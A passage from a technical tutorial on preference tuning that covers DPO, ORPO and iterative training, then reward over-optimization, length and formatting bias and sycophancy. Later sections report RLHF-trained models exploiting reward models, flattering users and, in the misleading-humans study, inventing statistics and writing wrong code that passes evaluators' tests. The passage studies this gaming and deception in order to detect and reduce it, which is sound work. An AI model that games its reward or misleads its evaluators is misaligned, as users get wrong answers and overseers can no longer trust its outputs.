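This formula is little use for writing answers, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer to the prompt. But it also works in reverse. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log( π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

A reward can therefore be read off from how far its best policy raises or lowers each answer's probability. Z(x) is still there, but the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to one prompt. Z(x) is the same for both answers, so it cancels:

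r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) = β log( π*(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − β log( π*(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) )

Nobody knows π*, so DPO puts the policy in training, π, in its place and inserts the difference into the reward model's loss:

loss = −log σ( β log( π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − β log( π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ) )

Suppose β is 0.1, the preferred answer has a log ratio of +2, and the rejected answer has a log ratio of −3. The policy is then about 7 times as likely as the reference model to write the preferred answer, and about a twentieth as likely to write the rejected one.

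margin = 0.1 × (2 − (−3)) = 0.5
loss = −log σ(0.5) = −log 0.62 = 0.47

Before training, the two models are identical, so both log ratios are 0 and the loss is 0.69.

Each update raises the log-probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight of β × σ(−margin). This weight shrinks as the margin grows. In the example, it is 0.1 × 0.38 = 0.038. When Rafailov and colleagues left the weighting out, the model could degenerate.

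The policy now also serves as a reward model, whose score for an answer is β times the log ratio. Rafailov and colleagues prove that rewards of this form can represent any preferences that the Bradley–Terry model allows. For any reward function, there is one of this form that differs only by a constant for each prompt and therefore implies the same preferences.

### Zephyr and Tülu 2

DPO became the usual method for open-weight models largely because it needs less memory and time than PPO. By the same estimates as for PPO, full training of an 8B model takes 144 GB for the policy and the reference model, half of PPO's 288 GB. Because the pairs never change, a trainer can also run the reference model over them once, store the log-probability of each answer and unload the model, which leaves 128 GB. The policy generates no text during training, which removes the slowest part of RLHF. DPO needs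 gradients and the probability of every token in both answers, so it requires either the model's weights or a tuning service that offers DPO.

Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) gave an early demonstration in *Zephyr*. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B, an open-weight base model, on about 200,000 conversations written by GPT-3.5 Turbo, then ran DPO on the AI-labelled pairs in UltraFeedback. Each run typically took two to four hours on 16 A100 GPUs. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers in two-turn conversations from 1 to 10, Zephyr scored 7.34, compared with 6.86 for Meta's Llama 2 Chat 70B, which was trained with RLHF on human labels. Zephyr was much weaker at maths and code than the leading closed models.

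The team also trained Mistral 7B in four ways, with one pass over each dataset. AlpacaEval here means the original version, which compares answers with those of an older OpenAI model.

| Training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO only | 4.76 | 30.8 |
| SFT only | 6.64 | 85.7 |
| SFT, then more SFT on UltraFeedback's best answers | 6.19 | 78.5 |
| SFT, then DPO | 7.00 | 86.1 |

Applying DPO directly to the base model failed. In one example, the model answered a riddle correctly but then kept printing chat markers because it had not learned the chat template. Training the model further to imitate the best answers didn't help, so the rejected answers were useful. However, DPO's gain on AlpacaEval is within the margin of error. GPT-4 also both labelled the training pairs and judged the tests, and it is known to favour models trained on its own output.

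A month later, the Allen Institute for AI used nearly the same settings to train Tülu 2, a set of models based on Llama 2 with up to 70 billion weights. *Camels in a Changing Climate* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports that DPO also worked at this larger scale, raising the 70B model's AlpacaEval win rate from 86.6 to 95.1 per cent. But it lowered the model's score on TydiQA, a multilingual reading test, from 53.6 to 35.8. Both teams used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, a fortieth of Zephyr's rate for SFT.

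### Ageing pairs and falling probabilities

In theory, DPO and reinforcement learning on a fitted reward model have the same best policy. That result assumes enough pairs to settle the preference between any two answers. Real datasets contain a tiny share of the possible pairs, and the answers usually come from other models or an older checkpoint. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the policy's answers look less like those in the dataset as training proceeds. If the policy develops a new fault partway through, no pair contains it, so the loss doesn't discourage it. A reward model would score the new answers, though not always correctly.

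Training can also make the preferred answer less likely, because the loss depends only on the gap between the two log ratios. If both fall by 4 in the worked example, to −2 and −7, the margin is still 0.5 and the loss is still 0.47, but the policy is now only about a seventh as likely as the reference model to write the preferred answer. The lost probability goes to other answers, and the pair gives no information about whether those are good.

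Researchers call this likelihood displacement. It is harmless if the answers that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, but *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) shows that they can be worse. In its experiments with a single prompt and one-token answers, when the preferred and rejected tokens had similar meanings, the tokens that gained the most probability often meant the opposite of the preferred one. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that the probabilities of both answers also fell sharply on test pairs not used in training.

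When a preferred answer's probability falls during DPO, the main suspected cause is its similarity to the rejected answer. In an experiment in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), one training step that raised the probability of a preferred answer also raised the probability of answers with a similar meaning, and hardly affected unrelated ones. Lowering the probability of a rejected answer could likewise lower that of a preferred answer that resembles it. A DPO run should therefore log the preferred answers' average log-probability as well as the margin. If the log-probability drops steeply, it may help to remove pairs with near-identical answers, stop earlier, or add an SFT loss on the preferred answers.

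### DPO compared with PPO

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared DPO and PPO on the same labelled data in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. They started from the 13B Tülu 2 model after SFT and used five preference datasets, each cut to at most 60,908 pairs. For DPO, they trained the model directly on the pairs. For PPO, they trained a reward model on the pairs, then had the policy answer the same prompts. The table shows averages over six categories of tests, on which the starting model scored 56.8.

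| Preference data | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| StackExchange votes | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| Anthropic's helpful and harmless data | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar (AI labels) | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback (AI labels) | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO outperformed DPO on every dataset, by 0.7 points on average, and the difference was statistically significant (p < 0.05). Its largest gains were in coding (2.9 points), safety (2.3) and reasoning (1.3), but it scored 2.5 points lower on truthfulness. The choice of data mattered far more than the choice of algorithm, since DPO's scores varied by 6.3 points across datasets. A team with a weak dataset would gain more from replacing it than from switching to PPO.

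PPO can also use unlabelled prompts. Ivison and colleagues raised accuracy on GSM8K from 46 to 62 per cent using prompts from its training set and a 70B reward model. Extra prompts can also lower scores. On a Llama 3 8B model, DPO averaged 64.1 and PPO with a 70B reward model averaged 65.8, but PPO fell to 58.9 when they added more maths and coding prompts.

### Repeated rounds with fresh answers

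The 2024 comparison changed two things at once: the loss, and whether the policy trained on its own current answers. Later work separates them by giving DPO fresh answers too. *MaPPO* (2025) sets out the usual procedure, called iterative DPO:

1. Divide the prompts into several equal subsets.
2. Freeze the current policy and have it write two answers to each prompt in one subset.
3. Score the answers with a reward model, and label the higher-scoring one as preferred.
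4. Train on these pairs, then repeat with the next subset and the updated policy.

Online DPO generates new answers with the current model at every training step, often sampling several per prompt and pairing the best with the worst. Semi-online DPO makes less frequent updates to the model that generates the answers.

*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) compares these versions on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. Online DPO and GRPO did about equally well, and both clearly beat DPO on fixed pairs. Semi-online DPO came close to the online methods. This suggests that PPO's earlier lead came mostly from training on fresh answers rather than from its loss, although the experiment used GRPO instead of PPO.

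*Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) also finds that iterative DPO consistently beats the fixed-pair version. One reason it gives is that a separately trained preference model classified newly generated answers more accurately than the reward implied by a DPO policy. *Self-Guided Plan Extraction for Instruction-Following Tasks with Goal-Conditional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a narrow exception to the general pattern. DPO slightly outperformed GRPO at training a model to write plans for another agent, with a success rate of 21 per cent compared with 18 per cent.

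Using fresh answers during training brings back much of the work that DPO avoided, because the answers have to be generated and then judged, usually by a reward model. It still doesn't require a value network. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) adopts a compromise from the Tülu 3 recipe that takes less work. It samples one batch of answers from the starting model before training and mixes the resulting pairs with existing ones, so the new pairs are on-policy at least when training begins.

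### How OLMo 3 builds its pairs

Ettinger and colleagues trained OLMo 3's reasoning model on preference pairs made without human labels or an AI judge. For each of 200,000 prompts, Qwen3 32B wrote the preferred answer and Qwen3 0.6B, which has about a fiftieth of the weights, wrote the rejected one. They filtered the preferred answers but not the rejected ones, since a mistake in a rejected answer may provide a useful contrast. The idea, known as delta learning, is that the difference between the two answers matters more than how good either one is.

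A direct test supports this. A 7B development model averaged 70.3 on ten benchmarks after SFT. More SFT on the 32B model's answers lowered the average to 64.5, while DPO on the same answers paired with the weak model's raised it to 72.9. DPO also improved the results of later reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which brought the average to 74.1 after DPO and 71.9 without DPO, in single runs.

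For the version that answers without visible reasoning, the team also had GPT-4.1 judge answers from a pool of models. Replacing the older models in the pool with stronger ones did not help at first, probably because all the answers were now good and those in each pair no longer differed much in quality.

| Preference data for the 7B assistant | Average of nine tests |
|---|---|
| None (after SFT) | 51.9 |
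| Pairs from the previous OLMo | 55.5 |
| Updated models and judge | 55.4 |
| The same, always including weak models | 56.3 |
| The same, with the worst answer as the rejected one | 57.4 |
| Qwen3 32B against Qwen3 0.6B | 57.6 |
| Judged pairs and Qwen3 pairs together | 60.4 |

Larger models also write longer answers, so training on the pairs rewards length. In a fifth of the unfiltered Qwen3 pairs, the preferred answer was at least 564 tokens longer. For chat and multi-turn prompts, the team kept only pairs whose answers differed in length by no more than 100 tokens. This lowered maths test scores somewhat, but staff nearly always preferred the shorter answers, and the 7B model ended up better after reinforcement learning. As the dataset grew, scores on AlpacaEval and on logic puzzles stopped improving at around 75,000 to 100,000 pairs.

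Newer results cast doubt on using only two models. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, point out that two models differ in style as well as quality. If the larger model uses some feature of style in a share p_c of its answers and the smaller one in a share p_r, then a guess based on that feature alone identifies the preferred answer with accuracy

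1/2 + |p_c − p_r| / 2

If the preferred answers all come from a model that uses bullet points 80 per cent of the time, and the rejected answers from one that uses them 30 per cent of the time, then picking the answer with bullet points, and choosing at random when both or neither have them, identifies the preferred answer 75 per cent of the time. The policy can therefore lower its loss by learning to write bullet points. Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't remove this shortcut.

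Curci and colleagues trained six assistants of 1.5 to 8 billion weights with DPO. All six improved on average when the preference pairs came from judged answers by many models. When the pairs came from only two models, Qwen3 4B and 0.6B, half got worse and the rest stayed the same or improved much less. Changing the two models did not solve the problem. For a 1B OLMo 2 model, the judged data added 4.8 points, while data from single pairs of models subtracted 0.1 on average. Using more models helped somewhat even without a judge.

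These findings conflict with those of Ettinger and colleagues, whose two-model pairs did as well as the judged ones. OLMo 3 was a newer model, and its developers tuned the amount of data and limited differences in length, but nobody has shown which of these explains the conflict. Both sets of results favour using more than two models, and OLMo 3's best data mixed the two kinds of pairs.

### Combining SFT and preferences in one stage

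Zephyr's DPO-only run failed because the base model had never learned to act as an assistant. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, avoid a separate SFT stage by training on the preferred answers and penalizing the rejected ones at the same time. Let P be the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gives to an answer's tokens. The odds of the answer are P / (1 − P), and the loss is

loss = −log P(y_w) − λ log σ( log( odds(y_w) / odds(y_l) ) )

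The −log P(y_w) term is the ordinary SFT loss. The other term is a penalty that grows as the rejected answer becomes more likely relative to the preferred one. If P is 0.5 for the preferred answer and 0.4 for the rejected one, the odds are 1 and 0.67. The SFT loss is then 0.69 and the penalty is 0.51, which a λ of 0.1 reduces to 0.05. The SFT term therefore dominates, which also works against likelihood displacement. The penalty is included because SFT alone does not separate the two answers. When the researchers fine-tuned a small model on only the preferred answers, the rejected ones became more likely too.

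ORPO needs no reference model. Mistral 7B trained with ORPO on UltraFeedback alone won 11.3 per cent of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, against 11.0 for Zephyr. That difference is well within the margin of error, but ORPO did not use the 200,000 conversations that Zephyr was trained on. Phi-2, a 2.7B base model, scored 71.8 per cent on the original AlpacaEval after ORPO, against 50.6 after SFT followed by DPO.

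The second comparison is less convincing because its SFT and DPO baselines were probably weak. Hong and colleagues also tried SFT and DPO on Llama 2 7B and got outputs too poor to evaluate, although the Tülu 2 team had successfully trained the same base model that way. ORPO looks like a low-compute way to get a usable assistant, but there is little evidence that it beats a well-run SFT stage followed by DPO.

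### Choosing a route

DPO on fixed pairs is the better choice when a team has a good SFT model, suitable pairs and only a few GPUs, and mainly wants better conversation. It is also worth running before reinforcement learning, as OLMo 3's developers did. An 8B run at β = 0.1 and a learning rate near 5 × 10⁻⁷ takes little enough compute to repeat with different datasets, which is probably the best use of a small budget.

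Iterative DPO should do better if the team has a reward model it trusts or can pay for new labels between rounds. It suits teams that can't run generation and training at the same time, since each round finishes generation before training starts.

PPO, RLOO or GRPO makes more sense when rewards come from an automatic check, when there are many unlabelled prompts for the skills that matter, or when the policy has to move far from its starting point. The team also needs the hardware and the patience to debug the run. If the reward model is weak, the extra work may not improve the model.

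ORPO fits a narrower case, where you have a raw base model, one preference dataset with good preferred answers, and too little memory or time for two training stages. If the preferred answers are bad but better than the rejected ones, ORPO's SFT term will teach the model to imitate them, so DPO after a separate SFT stage is safer.

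## How models exploit the reward

A reward model estimates quality from a limited number of comparisons, and some of its estimates are too high. Training reinforces high-scoring answers, including overrated ones. Sometimes the result is obvious nonsense, like the run-together words in two of Huang and colleagues' training runs. Most exploitation is harder to spot. The answers get longer, agree with the user more often, or argue more persuasively for a wrong conclusion, and someone who reads only a few may think they have improved.

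In over-optimization, the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the saying that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

### Why high scores become less reliable

Suppose a score is the sum of an answer's true quality and an independent error, both normally distributed. If an answer scores s points above average, its quality is above average by an expected

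s × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

If the reward model's random error has the same variance as true quality, an answer that scores 2 points above average is expected to be only 1 point better. A higher score still means a better answer on average, so random error of this kind cannot make quality fall. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, conclude that a fall must have another cause. They mainly suspect that the policy begins to write answers unlike any in the comparisons. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the data, the reward model may keep adding points for length after more text has stopped helping.

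Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive which habits will spread. Let g be 1 if an answer has some feature, such as a bulleted list, and 0 if it doesn't. At the exact optimum π* of the KL-penalized objective, the share of answers with that feature changes by

E_π*[g] − E_ref[g] = Cov_ref( g, exp(r/β) ) / Z

The covariance is over the reference model's answers to the prompt, and Z is the average of exp(r/β) over the same answers. A feature becomes more common if it tends to appear in high-scoring answers, whether or not it made them better. If the reference model always or never shows the feature, the covariance is zero and the feature's frequency doesn't change. Optimization therefore amplifies features that the reference model already shows in some answers, and the same reward model can change two reference models differently.

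### The rise and fall of the gold score

Measuring over-optimization with human raters would take a very large number of labels, so Gao and colleagues at OpenAI used InstructGPT's 6B reward model as a "gold" model in their place. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90,000 of them to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights. They then optimized a policy against each small model, with best-of-N or PPO, and scored the results with the gold model. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the small model's score kept rising.

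Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting one. Two formulas fitted the gold score R, counted from zero at the start:

best-of-N: R = d (α − β d)
PPO: R = d (α − β log d)

Here α sets the early gain per unit of distance, and β sets how fast that gain shrinks. (This β is a fitted number, unrelated to the KL coefficient.) For best-of-N, the slope α − 2βd reaches zero at d = α / (2β). With α = 1 and β = 0.1, R peaks at d = 5, where it equals 5 × (1 − 0.5) = 2.5.

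| d | KL | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 9 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 25 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 49 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 100 | 0 |

These coefficients are only for illustration. Best-of-N would need about 200 billion samples per prompt to reach a KL of 25, and the largest test used 60,000, for a KL of about 10. That test is good evidence for the formula because the researchers had chosen the formula using data with at most 1,000 samples. For PPO, the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), and R = βd at that point.

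Larger reward models had a lower β, so policies optimized against them could move further from the initial policy before quality fell. More labels helped too, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A 6B policy started with a higher gold score than a 1.2B one and gained less from optimization, but both peaked at almost the same KL. PPO used far more KL than best-of-N for the same improvement, so a safe KL for one method can't be used to set a limit for the other.

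The experiment uses a gold model in place of human labellers and treats its scores as correct, so it leaves out the errors those labellers would make.

### Later results on labels and KL

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the amount of preference data affects the peak. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the achievable gain grows roughly as

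√min( log M, K )

When K is smaller than log M, the policy stops before it has gained all it can from the labels. When log M is smaller, further optimization risks exploiting the reward model's errors. The researchers trained Qwen3 reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion weights on 600 to 300,000 labels from a 70B gold model. With error-free labels, a curve in √log M explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in the peak gain. A curve in log M fitted nearly as well, so the exact form is uncertain, but both imply sharply diminishing returns. If the gain is proportional to √log M, raising M from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons increases it by 12 per cent, for ten times the labelling cost. The tests used best-of-N and a reweighting of sampled answers, with no policy training or human labels.

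Methods without a separate reward model have the same problem. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues studied DPO and related methods in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), and Aouad and colleagues report that quality also rises and then falls with these methods. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), over-optimization can appear before training completes one pass through the data.

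A KL value that was safe in one training run may not be safe in another. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) describes Pythia models trained with an objective that does not refer to the starting model. The models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion weights did not immediately collapse at KL values that came with severe over-optimization in the model with 2.8 billion. Ordinary training with a KL penalty stayed stable.

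### Stopping early, new labels and several reward models

Early stopping is the simplest remedy. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score in their PPO runs depended only on how far the policy had moved, so a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping sooner. The penalty raised the small reward model's score at a given KL without measurably raising the gold score, though they warn that this could depend on their settings. Stopping early avoids the fall in the gold score but can't add quality that the reward model fails to measure. A team also needs an independent measure to find where quality peaks, since the reward model's own score shows no peak.

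Fresh labels attack the cause more directly. People compare the current policy's answers, including the overrated ones, and the team retrains the reward model on the result. If a run covers the distance d in k equal rounds with a new reward model each time, the PPO formula predicts an extra gain of

β d log k

With α = 1 and β = 0.4, the gold score in a single round peaks at about 1.8, at d ≈ 4.5. Four rounds over the same distance would add about 2.5 to that score, which seems implausibly large. The prediction assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances simply add up, and nobody had tested it when Gao and colleagues published it. New labels also repeat any biases the labellers share.

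Using several reward models helps when their errors differ. Suppose three of them give an odd answer 2.4, 2.3 and 0.6, and a plain answer 1.9, 1.8 and 1.7. The plain answer has a slightly higher average and a much higher lowest score. But if all three models learned from labels that favour long answers, they will all overrate the same long answers. Aouad and colleagues cite several papers in which such ensembles reduced the damage. The title of one, by Eisenstein and colleagues (2023), says that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Each extra model also takes up memory.

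### Length

Longer answers often contain more useful information, so labellers have some reason to prefer them, but reward models exaggerate this preference. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained Llama 7B models with PPO on three preference datasets: questions answered from the web (WebGPT), technical questions (Stack) and conversations (RLCD). To separate the effect of length from other improvements, they sorted answers into groups of similar length and measured how much the reward rose within each group.

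| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer won | 56% | 60% | 63% |
| Correlation of reward with length, same prompt | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before and after PPO | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| Share of reward gain within length groups | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the SFT model, ordinary PPO | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the SFT model, length as the only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

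WebGPT's labelers only slightly preferred longer answers, but the reward models trained on their labels strongly favored them. The models had learned little from most pairs, and the pairs they predicted confidently tended to be those where labelers preferred the longer answer.

The bottom two rows are a problem for anyone who relies on win rates. A reward based on length alone did about as well as a learned reward model. The judges, AI models that simulate human preferences, may be biased towards length. That can't be the whole explanation, because choosing the longest of eight SFT answers did worse on WebGPT and RLCD, even though it produced longer answers. The researchers suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetition, so the policy lengthened its answers with more descriptive text instead.

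Recent models' answers can still grow longer during training. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), standard GRPO doubled the average length of Qwen3-8B's answers to a set of difficult chat requests, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. Part of such growth can come from how GRPO averages the loss, according to the review *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026).

Reward models can also be biased towards concise answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tests five reward models on pairs of correct and incorrect maths solutions. An older model, built on DeBERTa, chose the correct solution 84 per cent of the time when it was the wordy one and 50 per cent when it was the concise one. For the Allen Institute's Llama 8B reward model, the figures were 56 and 81 per cent. A length penalty would make that model's bias worse, so it makes sense to measure the direction of the bias before applying one.

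The obvious remedy is to subtract points for length. When Singhal and colleagues tried this, PPO failed to raise the reward at all on two of the three datasets. On the third, the answers became shorter but lost to ordinary PPO's in 56 per cent of comparisons. Balancing the preference data, so that long and short answers win equally often, worked best on Stack, where answers shrank to 148 tokens and beat ordinary PPO's 57 per cent of the time. On WebGPT, balancing left the reward model barely more accurate than chance, and on RLCD the correlation between reward and length hardly changed.

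A penalty can also work as intended but do damage elsewhere. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct using GRPO and the 8B Skywork-Reward-V2, with four runs each at penalties of 0, 4 and 8 points per 100 tokens.

| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Confidence the model states | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (free answers) | 0.56 | 0.41 |

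Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a team that checked only those would have missed the loss. RLHF without the length penalty changed neither confidence nor TriviaQA accuracy. The researchers' explanation is that the penalty discourages hedging, because qualifications add words, and the policy then gets reward by sounding sure.

Correcting the reward model's scores after training can make its length bias worse. Lamparth and colleagues re-tested a published correction on five reward models, and it cut the average correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04 when answers to all prompts were pooled. But among answers to the same prompt, which is the comparison that matters for training the policy, the correction made the four most recent models favour shorter answers. In three of them, this new bias was stronger than the original length bias.

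*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* reports the best result for a length remedy applied during training. Its method rescales rewards within each group of answers. With it, Qwen3-8B's score on the chat requests rose from 77.2 to 92.8, with answers averaging 1,178 tokens. These figures don't show whether the model also became more confident or less accurate, which a team should check before adopting any such method, given Lamparth and colleagues' results.

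### Lists and other formatting

Formatting spreads by the same mechanism. Suppose that 30 per cent of the reference model's answers contain a bulleted list, that a list adds 0.2 to the score, and that the scores are otherwise alike. With a KL coefficient of 0.05, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of a list by exp(0.2 / 0.05), or about 55, which raises the share of answers with a list to 96 per cent. Real runs stop well before the optimum, but they also produce more lists, and a 0.2-point difference is small enough to go unnoticed in a table of scores.

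Researchers have measured formatting bias less thoroughly than length bias. Formatting bias can enter through the preference data, as in Curci and colleagues' bullet-point example. Zhu and colleagues' one-token verdicts were much less accurate on RM-Bench, which deliberately varies style, than on the original RewardBench. However, RM-Bench also has subtler errors, which probably explain part of the drop.

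In an afternoon, a team can measure how much formatting affects its own reward model's scores. It uses a program to turn the lists, headings and bold text in a few hundred answers into plain paragraphs, then scores both versions and averages the difference. If the difference is large, the team can add preference pairs in which the plainly formatted answer is better, or draw the answers from more models. Subtracting a fixed amount for each list is riskier, because recipes and installation steps should have lists, and because of what happened with the length penalty.

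### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is the tendency to go along with what a user believes, even when the user is wrong. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues found it in five leading assistants across several kinds of free-form task, as *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity* (2026) recounts. They also found that labellers in Anthropic's helpful and harmless comparisons were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views, other qualities being equal. In the best-known case, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become "excessively flattering", according to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026).

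Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models give higher scores to answers that agree with a user's mistake. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user's wrong suggestion and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of questions. The researchers then ran best-of-N on both these questions and the rest. As N grew, sycophancy rose where the reward model favoured agreement and fell where it favoured correction, so an overall average can hide both changes.

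The reward only partly explains sycophancy. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy in 13 checkpoints from five open-weight families, including base models and, for two recipes, every stage of post-training. They distinguish deferring to a claim in the prompt from giving up an answer after the user objects.

Base models already defer to claims, and a professor's claim influences them more than one from a stranger who is usually wrong. In 196 of 200 comparisons of such pairs, the more influential claim was the same for the base model and its released descendant.

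Models mostly start giving in to objections during post-training. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models that could take the test generally kept their correct answers. The released models dropped more than half of the correct answers they held loosely, and between 6 and 52 per cent of those they held most firmly. They already gave in after SFT. In the Tülu 3 family, the SFT model gave in most and DPO reduced the behaviour, while in OLMo 2 the behaviour increased at every stage. A team that finds sycophancy after RLHF should therefore test its SFT checkpoint before blaming the reward model.

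Yao and colleagues also explain why simple tests can mislead. A claim changes an answer only if it shifts the log-odds by more than the model's lead for its own answer. For example, a claim that shifts the log-odds by 2 overturns a lead of 1 but not a lead of 3. Post-training made these leads 2 to 20 times larger, so a released model may change its answer less often just because it is more confident, whether or not the answer is correct. These experiments used multiple-choice questions and mainly models with 7 to 8 billion weights, and they provide little evidence about models that reason before answering.

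One remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward when an answer endorses a false belief. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement, but they did not train a model with it. They cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling. The penalty depends on a detector that can recognize agreement, which is often implicit, and a policy trained against the detector may learn to exploit its mistakes.

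They also conjecture that labels are more biased when the person who wrote the prompt judges the answers, which would be a reason to give the two jobs to different people, at least for factual questions. For a team on a small budget, the best first step is to repeat the test with agreeing and correcting answers on its own reward model. The test needs no training run and shows which kinds of question need more labels.

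### Wrong answers that persuade

A careful reader could in principle see the fault in the cases so far. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested what happens when checking is hard. They trained a Llama 2 7B model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and a 7B DeepSeek model to write programs. For the questions, one reward model was trained on judgements of such arguments and another on Chatbot Arena votes. For the programs, the reward was 1 if the code passed the two simplest tests, which imitates how their evaluators checked code.

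The researchers then hired 35 people to judge the answers, with three minutes per answer, and 10 programming students to judge the code, with ten minutes per program. Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after PPO, while the share of correct outputs barely changed. The table gives the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted as correct.

| Task and reward | Before PPO | After PPO |
|---|---|---|
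| Questions, judgements of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they had not become lazier. The trained model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and its arguments had fewer contradictions. Its wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test that an evaluator wrote. One of them passed only 27 per cent of the full test set, while the untrained model's attempt passed 58 per cent but failed the evaluator's first test.

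New labels from people under the same time pressure would reward the same tricks, and an independent AI judge may reward them too. A classifier that uses the network's internal states did little better than guessing here, though it had worked nearly perfectly on a model deliberately trained to misbehave. Training on true correctness improved the model's performance on the task and made it mislead people far less often when it was wrong. Where a known answer or a full set of tests exists, it should therefore replace human judgement. Elsewhere, evaluators need more time, access to sources and some help checking them.

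The experiment used small models from 2023 and covered two tasks. Three minutes is a short time to read a 5,000-token passage, but many preference labels come from people who take even less time.

### A small audit

A team can tell real improvement from reward exploitation by tracking the model's answers to the same prompts throughout training and scoring them without the reward model.

1. Save checkpoints often, and pick the ones nearest to a KL of 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25. These are equal steps in d, the distance in Gao and colleagues' formulas.
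2. Set aside prompts that training never uses: 200 ordinary requests, 500 factual questions with known answers, and 100 questions to ask both neutrally and with a wrong suggestion from the user.
3. Have every checkpoint and the SFT model answer them, with the same sampling settings.
4. Ask people who don't know which model is which to compare each checkpoint's answers to the ordinary requests with the SFT model's. Check the factual answers automatically, and let the model write them freely, since multiple-choice scores missed the damage in Lamparth and colleagues' runs.
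5. Record length, the share of answers with lists, stated confidence, and how often the model adopts the user's wrong suggestion or gives in to "Are you sure?".
6. Read the 20 answers with the highest reward at each checkpoint, and 20 that the reward model liked but people didn't.

At six minutes each, the human comparisons take about 100 hours and cost $2,800 to $9,000 at the pay rates Zhang and colleagues report. A cheaper version would use an AI judge from another model family and have people check a sample of its verdicts.

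The results of a run might look like this. The numbers are invented.

| KL | Reward score | Win rate over SFT | Win rate at similar length | Facts correct | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | – | 56% | 200 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 58% | 57% | 57% | 215 |
| 9 | 1.1 | 64% | 61% | 56% | 240 |
| 16 | 1.4 | 66% | 54% | 51% | 330 |
| 25 | 1.7 | 65% | 49% | 44% | 450 |

Up to a KL of 9, the gain looks real because people prefer the answers even at similar length and accuracy does not suffer. Beyond that, later checkpoints look as good or better on reward and ordinary win rate, but the extra approval comes from longer answers and accuracy falls, so the checkpoint at 9 is the best one to keep. With 200 comparisons, the standard error of a win rate is about 3.5 points, so the difference between 64 and 66 per cent is too small to be meaningful. The fall in accuracy from 56 to 44 per cent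 on 500 questions is far too large to be chance. The win rates at similar length are noisier because they are based on fewer pairs, and they may understate the gain where a question needed a longer answer.

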